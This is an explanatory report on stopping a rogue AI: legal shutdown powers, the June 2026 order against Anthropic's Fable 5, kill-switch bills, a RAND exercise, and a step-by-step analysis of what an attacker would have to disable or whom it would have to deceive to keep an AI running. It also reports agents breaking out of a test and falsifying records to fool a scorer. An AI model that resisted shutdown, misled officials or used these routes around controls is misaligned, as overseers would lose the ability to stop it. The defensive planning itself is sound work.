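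Others think large models are too conspicuous to hide for long, because they need servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that somebody has to house, cool and pay for. The more work the copies do, the more victims, bills and traffic they produce for investigators to follow. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, one expert compares Palisade's test environments to soft jelly, meaning that real networks would be harder to break into.

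The two sides partly answer different questions. An AI might keep a few copies alive somewhere for years, as Sality's operator did with infected computers, and still be unable to run enough of them to do much damage. Gruetzemacher would count that as containment. People could plausibly contain a model as large as Kimi K3 in this sense if the cloud providers and the main governments cooperated. They are much less likely to delete every stored copy, and for an open-weight model that is hopeless, because thousands of people may have downloaded the weights legitimately.

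The argument that rogue copies would be conspicuous gets weaker as small models improve. In the Palisade tests, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights never produced a working copy in 25 attempts. Its successor, with the same number of weights and on the same single chip, did so in 4 of 31. If models that fit on one chip become able to do what only the largest can do now, copies could hide on any powerful desktop computer, not just on eight-chip servers. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because every year of delay adds chips that nobody has recorded.

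## Who may order a shutdown, and how long would it take?

Some people who could turn off a rogue AI's machines may refuse, and officials would then need legal authority to compel them. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials have a fast, lawful way to cut an AI's electricity, which leaves the courts as the realistic route.

A government can also give orders to the AI's developer, as the US government did in June 2026. Anthropic took its two newest models offline about nine hours after the first call, although lawyers doubted that the order was legal.

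### Going to court

Federal prosecutors could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order to stop the cyber agent in the colocation data center. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, and it lasts up to 14 days. Prosecutors would not need a special law about AI, because the payments the agent extracts look like ordinary fraud, but prosecutors might struggle to say who committed it. In 2011 the US Justice Department obtained a restraining order that let it send stop commands to computers in a botnet called Coreflood. Prosecutors could also ask for a warrant to seize the servers.

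A judge on emergency duty can sign a shutdown order within hours, but gathering the evidence takes longer. Investigators have to show which building the agent is in, and the firm would sincerely tell the judge that it sees nothing wrong in its logs.

A company that contests the order can delay a shutdown by weeks. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that a mass shooter had used. Apple contested the order, and six weeks later the FBI dropped the case because it had found another way in. A data-center owner would have fewer grounds to object, since switching off a rack is much easier than writing new software, which is what Apple had been ordered to do. If the owner still refused, federal marshals could have an electrician cut the power.

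### Emergency powers

American presidents and their cabinets have emergency powers over electricity, communications and industry, but Congress wrote most of them to keep these systems running. The 202(c) orders of 2026, for instance, let the grid operator call on data centers' backup generators.

A 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act comes closer to what a shutdown would need. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can give utilities and grid operators orders to protect or restore the grid, for 15 days at a time. A cyberattack on the grid can justify the declaration, so an AI's attack on power stations might qualify. The colocation agent is a harder case because it has only taken money so far, though its break-ins at utilities might count as an imminent danger.

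For networks, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A rogue AI with no country behind it fits that condition poorly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government might stretch that act to claim a data center's computers for another purpose, which would stop the AI as a side effect, but the owner could object that no such purpose existed.

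These limits may matter less in a very grave emergency, when Colgan and colleagues think officials might disregard legal obstacles. American history offers some support. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although no law allowed it. The government held the mills for nearly all of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court struck down the seizure. An unlawful shutdown order could likewise stand long enough to be carried out, if people obeyed it.

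A utility engineer might refuse a shutdown order that could get the utility sued, unless the emergency was obvious, and an AI that hides its actions would keep it from being obvious.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations. Neither model had escaped anyone's control, but officials worried about misuse because researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

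*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reconstructs what happened next. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The time of the White House's first call to Anthropic comes from press reports summarized in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

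| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | The White House calls Anthropic and sets a deadline of about 90 minutes |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets a list of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
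| June 30 | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The order barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

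Companies that resold access had to act too. Amazon's cloud division announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all its customers, according to the news site The State of AI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company complied with the directive but objected to it. The company had seen the jailbreak at issue used only to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and clear process set out in law.

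Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

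### Why the order worked so quickly

Officials moved quickly partly because they consulted few people. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs a license. The essay argues that answering a foreigner's questions is probably not exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights or the code. The letter also applied to all foreigners, although the rule it relied on was about military-intelligence users from a few countries. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on June 23. But nobody had to settle these questions before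 the models went offline, because Anthropic chose to comply first and argue afterwards.

A government can therefore get a willing developer to act within hours, even on doubtful authority. Anthropic ran the service, knew the officials and had a lot to lose, including a planned stock market listing. It did not act on the phone call alone, and took the models offline only after the 90-minute deadline had passed and the written order had come.

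But closing a public service is easier than stopping a rogue AI. The order only restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic could have kept running them for its American staff. OpenAI took days to shut down every version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. A similar export order would not have stopped the colocation agent, because the agent needed no customers and the firm that ran it could have been entirely American.

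### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Reps. Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, published by Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Anthropic had shown the month before that some companies can, but no federal law requires them to keep that ability.

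The bill would create such a duty and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

- The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a serious incident has occurred.
- The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, such as suspending accounts, stopping the model or shutting it down.
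- The company acts as soon as practicable, keeps the weights and records, warns users and confirms that it has carried out the order.
- The department checks, by inspection if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

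Unlike the proposals that Colgan and colleagues criticize, the Kill Switch Act names the company that must act and requires proof that it did. But it applies only to companies that offer an AI system to others, and only if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million the year before. The colocation agent's mid-sized firm would almost certainly earn less than that. The agent's developer might qualify but could not reach the machines, and the data center's owner would not qualify just for housing them. The secretary could revise these definitions every year, so a later rule might close the gap.

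Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap in the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of an unreleased model. The bill would also give a company up to 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that a broad mandate would reach search engines and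 medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay.

The table compares the two bills with existing powers. The last column is an inference from what each order can require.

| Order | Who gives it | Who carries it out | Would it stop the colocation agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge, at prosecutors' request | The data center's owner or the firm, with marshals if they refuse | Yes, once investigators find it |
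| Grid security emergency | The energy secretary, after the president's declaration | The utility or grid operator | Doubtful, because the site has backup power |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | The developer and cloud providers | No, because it only limits foreigners' access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The homeland security secretary | Large companies that offer AI to others | Probably not, because the firm is too small |
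| AI Emergency Button Act (a bill) | The developer | The developer | No, because the developer can't reach the machines |

The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on November 26. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and he will join the House Democratic leadership in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump prefers to let the companies police themselves. The accord he and six technology executives signed in September relies mostly on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

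### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Even officials with clear legal powers have to agree on what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND simulation that tested this. In four runs, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what it meant, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

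The participants disagreed about who was behind the attack, and they favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A president who blames China might threaten it or retaliate, while one who blames a rogue AI needs Chinese officials to switch off machines in their own country. If the United States wrongly blamed China and threatened it, it could lose the help it needed most. The participants therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly.

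Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both wanted to find the source of the July attack, took nine days to trace it. A government that suspected a foreign power of an attack would get much less help.

But officials can take some useful steps without knowing who is behind an attack. A hospital can close an account that nobody there created, and a cloud company can suspend a server that is breaking into others, whoever controls it. Officials could order such steps at once and leave threats and retaliation until they know more. The exercise also involved an attack that had already spread widely, as in situation C. If a single agent were running in one building, someone could turn it off before finding out who built it.

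Many participants thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and a response to a real rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. Four runs of one scenario can't predict how a real cabinet would behave, but they suggest how experienced people might get stuck.

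### What RAND recommends

Somani and colleagues had examined the same problem from the developers' side three months earlier. They found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and that a model may act differently in a test than in use.

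They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers should write down who escalates a warning to whom, practice the procedure regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider requiring incident reports, protect employees who raise the alarm, and track computing resources.

A threshold agreed in advance would probably save the most time. In June, OpenAI's staff confirmed a warning and still let the test continue. The company's new 30-minute rule for alerts is the kind of threshold RAND found missing, although it applies only to OpenAI.

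### Wrongful and forged orders

Quick orders will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's report, which suggests that the June order achieved little. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but even the government thought the remedy was a better filter. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product for almost three weeks while Anthropic built that filter.

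Simple arithmetic still favors acting early when the danger is large. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless shutdown and H the harm that a shutdown would prevent. Shutting down is then the better choice if

p > C / H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless one-day shutdown costs $10 million and a rogue AI left running would cause $10 billion of harm. Officials should then order a shutdown whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds one in a thousand. But if they acted on every alarm that weak, about 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would be needless, and staff would soon stop taking the orders seriously.

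Officials can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. A disconnected server can return to service in minutes if the alarm was false, but a regional blackout can kill people before anyone corrects the mistake. The Kill Switch Act likewise calls for proportionate action, and the secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

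Forged orders are a different risk. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as police officers with urgent requests, Bloomberg reported the following year. An AI that can imitate an official's voice or take over an email account could deceive a data center's staff in the same way. It might order them to shut down AI tools that defenders rely on, such as the model Hugging Face used to read its logs, or send a false all-clear to the night shift that is about to turn it off.

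A technician can guard against both by calling back on a number agreed in advance and kept on paper, or by asking a second official to confirm. This takes perhaps ten minutes, far less than the hours a government needs to decide. The checks should be stricter for restarting a machine than for stopping it, because a false shutdown order wastes some hours of work, while a false all-clear could let the AI escape. If only one customer's rack is involved and no hospital depends on it, staff could disconnect it as soon as the call comes and verify the caller afterwards.

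## What would a cyberattacker have to disable to stay running?

To keep a rogue AI running, a cyberattacker has to break at least one of the six steps of a shutdown and keep it broken for long enough. The attacker may be the AI itself or people who help it. People can also do nearly every step in an older way, such as making a telephone call, driving somewhere or turning a switch by hand, and the attacker has to block that too.

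### The six steps and their substitutes

The table lists what an attacker would have to impair at each step and what people could use instead. The entries are inferences, because nobody has yet had to stop an AI that was deliberately obstructing its own shutdown.

| Step | What the attacker has to impair | For how long | What people can use instead | What keeps the substitute working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
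| Notice | Every record that would reveal the AI, including its victims' records | Until the AI has gained something lasting, such as a copy elsewhere | Victims' logs, bank statements, power meters | Logs that the AI cannot change, and an agreed list of warning signs |
| Locate | The records that link an attack to a building and a rack | The same | Calls to hosting companies, paper floor plans, a visit | A current list of machines, agents and owners |
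| Decide | The judgment of the few people with authority, or their contact with one another | The same | Deputies, a meeting in person | Written thresholds and standing instructions |
| Pass on the order | Telephone, email and messaging, all at once | At a known site, until a messenger arrives | Radio, satellite phone, travel | Printed contacts and drills |
| Carry it out | Remote controls, and then the staff on site | As long as anyone keeps trying | Manual operation | Hand-operated disconnects, mechanical keys, practice |
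| Keep it from restarting | The cleanup, through one missed copy or password | Indefinitely | Leaving machines disconnected, rebuilding from clean backups | Offline backups, and two people to approve a restart |

An attacker who wants nobody to notice the AI has to alter records held by many organizations. Besides its own firm's logs, the colocation agent would have to change the login records of every hospital it broke into and the bank statements that show its consulting fees. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose preparing for detection with Indications and Warning, a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect before an attack, then watch for them.

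Ordinary failures can hide an attack too. Between November 12 and 17, 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the National Security Agency all failed. Companies and officials blamed faulty updates, technical errors and maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies could rule out a cyberattack when they did not know the cause. Four days after air traffic stopped, the transportation secretary still had no clear explanation. An AI's attack that week could have passed for another software bug, at least for a few days.

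Locating the machines depends on seemingly unimportant records. Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, points out that people would also have to find whoever is responsible for the hardware. If an attacker made a data center's customer list unavailable, staff could still walk the halls and read the labels. At three minutes per rack, two technicians would need ten hours to check 400 racks, and a printed list would save nearly all of that time. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents and give each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access separately.

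Only a few people are authorized to order a shutdown, so an attacker has few targets at this step. Cutting them off from one another delays a shutdown by some hours at most if each has a deputy, and not at all if the staff on duty are allowed to act without them.

To stop an order from getting through, the attacker has to block every channel at once. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email and Teams chat service were down for nearly 24 hours on November 12. A company that kept its emergency contacts in its mailboxes and ran its crisis meetings on Teams would have lost access to both, but its mobile phones would still have worked.

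The air traffic failure a day later shows how useful a partial substitute can be. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air over the United States when communication between control centers broke down. All of them landed safely, and some radio frequencies and radar channels stayed available throughout, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Pilots also learn fixed procedures for losing radio contact, while a data center's night shift may never have practiced anything comparable.

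If an attacker cuts all communications, someone can still drive to the data center with the shutdown order. For a site 150 kilometers away, this delays the order by about two hours, provided the people who decide know the address and send the driver at once.

A cyberattacker would have the most trouble blocking a shutdown that people carry out in person. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who proposed the hunter/killer system, told USA Today (*AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*) that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", because somebody could unplug it or cut the power. An attack on remote controls would leave the breakers in the data hall working, so the attacker would also have to keep technicians away from them, or unwilling to use them, for as long as anybody wanted the AI stopped.

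Gruetzemacher argues that automatic cut-offs should disconnect the AI by default if someone compromises them. For example, if servers run only while they receive a fresh authorization every hour, an attacker who blocks communications shuts the AI down within the hour. To keep it running, the attacker has to forge authorizations. But ordinary network faults also stop legitimate work, which is probably why few companies would choose this design for machines that earn money.

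An attacker can defeat the last step without doing anything new, because one overlooked password or copy may be enough. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, writes in USA Today that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the small program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. If people switch off the model, the harness can connect to another company's model and carry on. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. That seems too pessimistic for agents that depend on commercial models, since the companies that run those models could share a description of the agent and refuse to serve it. But cleaning up still has to include the harness as well as the weights. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for checks, and requiring two people to authenticate themselves physically before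 a power plant comes back on.

### One working route or every copy

People who want to stop an AI at a known site need only one shutdown route that works. Suppose there are six routes, independent of one another, and a very capable attacker blocks each of them with probability 0.9. These figures are invented. The chance that the attacker blocks all six is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53.

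So even an attacker who blocks each of six shutdown routes 90% of the time has only about a 53% chance of keeping the AI running. With twelve routes, the chance drops to 28%. If the attacker blocks each route only half the time, the chance with six routes is less than 2%.

An attacker who plans to stay at a known site also has to block shutdown every day. Suppose only one route is left, and the attacker blocks it with probability 0.9 each day, again independently. The chance of blocking it every day is about 0.48 for a week and 0.04 for 30 days.

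The arithmetic reverses if copies run in many unknown places. Suppose there are 100 copies and people find each with probability 0.99, which is far better than police have done against botnets. The chance that they find all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Suppose defenders must find 100 copies of a rogue AI and have an independent 99% chance of finding each one. On average they would miss one, and they would have about a 37% chance of finding them all. To raise that chance to 90%, they would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each copy. The attacker would not have to disable anything in this case, because copies would survive when defenders failed to find them. A surviving copy may still be too small or too isolated to do much harm, so the 63% chance of missing at least one copy is not the chance that the shutdown fails altogether.

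Much of the value of acting early comes from stopping an AI before it copies itself outside its original data center. Until then, it has to block everyone who could shut it down, but afterward it can keep running if even one person overlooks a copy.

### A fault that blocks several routes at once

The figure of 0.53 holds only if the routes are independent. In practice they often share software, a telephone network or a login service, so one fault can disable several of them. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that its customers ran on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centers.

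CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand, which took some companies days.

Six shutdown routes through six different companies could still fail together in an outage like the one CrowdStrike's update caused, if all six companies used the same security software on the computers they need to look up a customer, receive an order or unlock a door. The AI might keep running through such an outage. CrowdStrike's update did not affect computers running Linux, and most AI servers run Linux.

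Suppose a shared fault blocks every route at once with probability c. Otherwise the attacker blocks each of n routes independently, with probability p. The chance that no route works is then

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

With six routes and invented figures, this gives:

| | No shared fault | Shared fault with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, who blocks each route with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
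| Weaker attacker, who blocks each route with probability 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.20 |

The shared fault makes little difference to the strong attacker, but it raises the weaker attacker's chance of success more than 200-fold. If the company adds a seventh route that relies on the same software, even a well-made one, the weaker attacker's chance stays at 0.20. If it instead adds a manual route that the fault cannot reach, the chance falls to 0.10, even if that route fails half the time.

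*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that people can conclude little about the overall risk from blocking one path to disaster until someone has checked for weaknesses that the other paths share.

People disagree about whether the November 2026 outages had a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence was statistically improbable and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, attributes the failures to coincidental glitches caused by old infrastructure and hurried software patching. Senator Mark Warner similarly said that AI now finds flaws in so many systems that companies and agencies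 have to patch them all at once. If that is right, hurried patching contributed to all the outages, even though each had its own bug.

The National Security Agency's network, which has no connection to the public internet, failed that week during routine maintenance. Isolation therefore protects a shutdown route from outside attackers but not from its own administrators' mistakes. The Microsoft outage the same week also broke the connections that feed data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, according to Protos, so an attacker who disabled shared infrastructure might hinder the AI as well as the people hunting it.

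### The technicians who could stop the AI also keep it running

The best-known reason to doubt that an AI would attack people on a large scale is that it needs them. An essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this argument in response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. According to the essay, the AI would then probably stop running. People operate the power plants that supply its electricity, and those plants have many parts that break. Its chips last five to seven years, and the factories that make new ones depend on a handful of suppliers, whose engineers keep much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

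A cyberattacker who only wants to prevent a shutdown also depends on the people who could carry one out, so it has to stop them from switching the AI off while letting them do their other work. The technicians who can open the breakers also replace failed pumps and power supplies. If the attacker locks them out of the data hall, nobody can repair the cooling. If it cuts their telephones, nobody can order diesel for the backup generators. If it keeps grid crews from reaching a substation to disconnect the site, they cannot repair the line after a storm either.

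An AI's dependence on people protects them less the longer it can run without them. A shutdown takes hours or days, while most equipment runs for weeks without attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of servers fail in a year. A site with 6,000 servers then loses about six a week. An AI that needs only 60 of them could keep running on the spares for decades, though a failed cooling system would stop it much sooner. Stored fuel would also last longer if everybody else stopped using it. This dependence is therefore a much stronger protection against an AI that wants to do without people permanently than against one that wants them out of the way for a few days.

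Even a weekend with the technicians away would do little for a rogue AI unless it used the time to move elsewhere, because the technicians would come back already warned and could still cut its power at the breakers.

Robots might eventually end an AI's dependence on human workers. The AI Impacts essay argues that robots with hands as good as human ones would still lack the particular skills, just as most people with good hands cannot make a computer chip. An AI would have to test whether it could maintain a grid or run a chip factory before it risked everything, and people could detect such tests much more easily than a hidden goal. One reader objected that the essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could do without a chip factory at first if it was confident it could build one before its existing chips wore out.

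The AI could also deceive or pay the people it needs. AI Impacts acknowledges this but thinks it would be hard, because the people who sustain the supply chain are numerous and live all over the world. But keeping a single data center running for a few months takes only a small number of people, and most of them would go on replacing parts and accepting deliveries without being persuaded, because that is their job. An AI that earned money and quietly paid its server bills would have no reason to interfere with them.

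MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay presenting its author's own views, describes a case in which the AI doesn't have to do even that much. People would willingly hand over important systems because the AI runs them better, and each improvement would become the new normal. In one example, a hospital uses AI to save 200 lives a week instead of 100. Anyone who then proposes removing the AI seems to be proposing 100 deaths a week. Here the technicians keep working, and nobody wants them to stop.

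The essay also describes how, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes in his honor. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. There would be a better reason for a shutdown to stop a rogue AI, but people would have to agree that the danger was real.

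The export-control order of June 2026 seems to count against this view, but it affected Fable 5, a model that nothing essential depended on yet. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein that describes the result as a de facto global shutdown. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, though, and people could go back to the models they had used the week before. The order therefore doesn't resolve MIRI's worry about a model that hospitals and banks have relied on for years.

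### Misleading the people who decide

An attacker may gain more from deceiving a few people than from disabling a lot of equipment, because every route for stopping an AI starts with somebody noticing a danger and deciding to act. If nobody does, the AI keeps running no matter how many of those routes still work.

Deception also avoids the attacker's conflict with the technicians, who stay at work and keep the cooling on. A reassuring report attracts less attention than sabotage. If a data center loses its telephones, remote controls and door locks in the same night, the staff have good reason to suspect an attack and may cut the power without waiting for an order. A false belief can also last until someone happens to check it, whereas damaged equipment gets repaired.

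OpenAI's staff let the June 27 test continue even though nobody had deceived them and they had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. In the RAND exercise, participants with full access to one another still disagreed about who was attacking them. An AI would only have to encourage doubts that people already have. For instance, it could suggest a familiar explanation, such as a software bug. Officials readily offered such an explanation for the November outages.

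False alarms could also weaken the response to an attack. That month, social media posts warned of a worldwide cyberattack on November 17, when hackers would supposedly empty bank accounts and shut off the internet for three months. People in the United States and Britain panicked and bought generators and emergency supplies. After several such scares, officials may mistake a true warning for another rumor.

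Deception has limits because the attacker has to keep its story consistent across organizations that hold their own records, and one doubtful person with the authority to disconnect a server can end the attack. There is also little evidence of how well an AI could deceive people this way. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool a scoring program, and no published case shows an AI deliberately misleading officials about whether to shut it down.

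Investigators also couldn't trust a summary of their logs written by a copy of the suspected model, so they need an unrelated model to read the logs and a person to check some of the original entries.

### Preparing for a day when the network is down

Most of the substitutes in the first table are cheap, but they become less reliable over time. For example, if 3% of the names and numbers on a printed contact list change every month, 9% of the list is wrong after three months and 31% after a year. Somebody therefore has to reprint the list every few months and shred the old copies, since a forged call to an outdated number could reach the wrong person.

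Many office phones now run over the internet and stop working when it goes down, and mobile networks become overloaded when everybody calls at once. In the US, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives approved officials and infrastructure operators priority on the telephone networks. Utilities often have their own radio systems. A data center could agree with its local utility on a radio channel or a satellite phone and spend a few minutes testing it each month.

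Drills find shared faults that nobody has written down. The most useful drill is probably to run the whole shutdown on an empty data hall with email, the login service and the electronic door locks switched off. Staff would learn, for example, whether the key to the breaker cabinet is in a drawer that opens with an electronic badge. Two hours of this twice a year for four shifts of five people takes 80 hours of work. Drills also maintain manual skills, which people lose if software does the job every day.

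Hand-operated disconnects matter most where everything else depends on networked controls. Gruetzemacher wants every large power plant and distribution system to keep a physical shutdown that people control and that no cyberattack can bypass on its own. The same principle would suit a data center's generators and battery units. Padlocks and printed diagrams also keep working after a faulty software update.

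He expects such preparation to also deter an AI from trying to escape human control, because the AI would be less sure of succeeding. That assumes the AI weighs its chances and can find out how well people have prepared. The drills would be worth having even if this assumption were wrong, because fires, floods and ordinary hackers also take networks down.

### A table of failsafes

*AI Takeover Failsafes* is one attempt to pair each safeguard with whatever would defeat it. It is an informal web page that accompanies a discussion post on LessWrong, an online forum, and it invites corrections. It considers a misaligned superintelligence, which is a much stronger opponent than the colocation agent, and covers 16 safeguards. Nine of them would leave modern society working, though some at a high cost. The other seven accept severe damage or the collapse of civilization so that humanity survives.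 Four examples show how it works:

| Safeguard | What would defeat it | When the page expects this |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of important AI decisions | An AI that acts too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to check | In 5 to 15 years |
| Laws against AI systems owning assets or signing contracts | People who act on the AI's behalf | Already emerging |
| Off switches built into AI chips | Chip factories that run without people | In 15 to 30 years |
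| Shutting down the world's power grids | Energy supplies that robots maintain | In 5 to 15 years |

The page treats robots that can maintain energy and supply chains as the most important threshold, because an AI that no longer depended on human crews could outlast a blackout. Its dates are one person's judgments, with no calculation behind them, and they differ slightly. The entry on power grids gives 5 to 15 years, while the summary puts the robots 10 to 20 years away.

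The list also skips the steps between restricting AI systems and destroying data centers or causing a global blackout. It omits a technician turning off one rack and an operator closing one site, although these are the easiest ways to stop an AI in a known building. And it considers each safeguard separately, so it does not show how hard it would be to defeat several at once.

In four of the page's 16 entries, the AI would defeat the safeguard partly by influencing people, whether by recruiting them, winning their trust, manipulating them or controlling the ones who authorize it to keep running. One of the four is the hardware dead man's switch, which stops an AI unless people keep confirming that it may run. The switch would work well against an attacker who cuts communications, but poorly against one who has persuaded the people who send the confirmation.

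## Is that easier or harder than disabling armed forces?

A cyberattacker protecting a rogue AI at a known site has to keep a few dozen civilians from switching it off, while one disabling armed forces has to keep hundreds of thousands of soldiers from seizing or destroying the same machines. The civilians are probably the easier target for a few hours or days, because few people could switch the AI off and most of them have never practiced. That advantage shrinks if the attacker has to hold out for months, and it depends on where the AI runs.

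A hundred soldiers with trucks, rifles and an electrician could probably close a data center without missiles or fighter jets. The active US Army has about 450,000 soldiers, so even if a cyberattack put 99% of them out of action, 4,500 would remain. To rule out a raid, an attacker therefore has to disable nearly every unit within reach, including infantry that depends little on computers.

The table compares the two targets on eight criteria. The entries are judgments and assume that the AI runs in one known building.

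| Criterion | Armed forces | Civilians who could stop the AI | Easier to disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | Thousands, many of which could raid a building | The firm, the data center's owner, a utility and a few network companies | Civilians |
| Reliance on networks | Heavy for aircraft, missiles and supply, light for infantry | Heavy for finding the site and passing on orders, light for opening a breaker | Neither |
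| Practice without networks | Regular | Some at utilities, little at data centers | Civilians |
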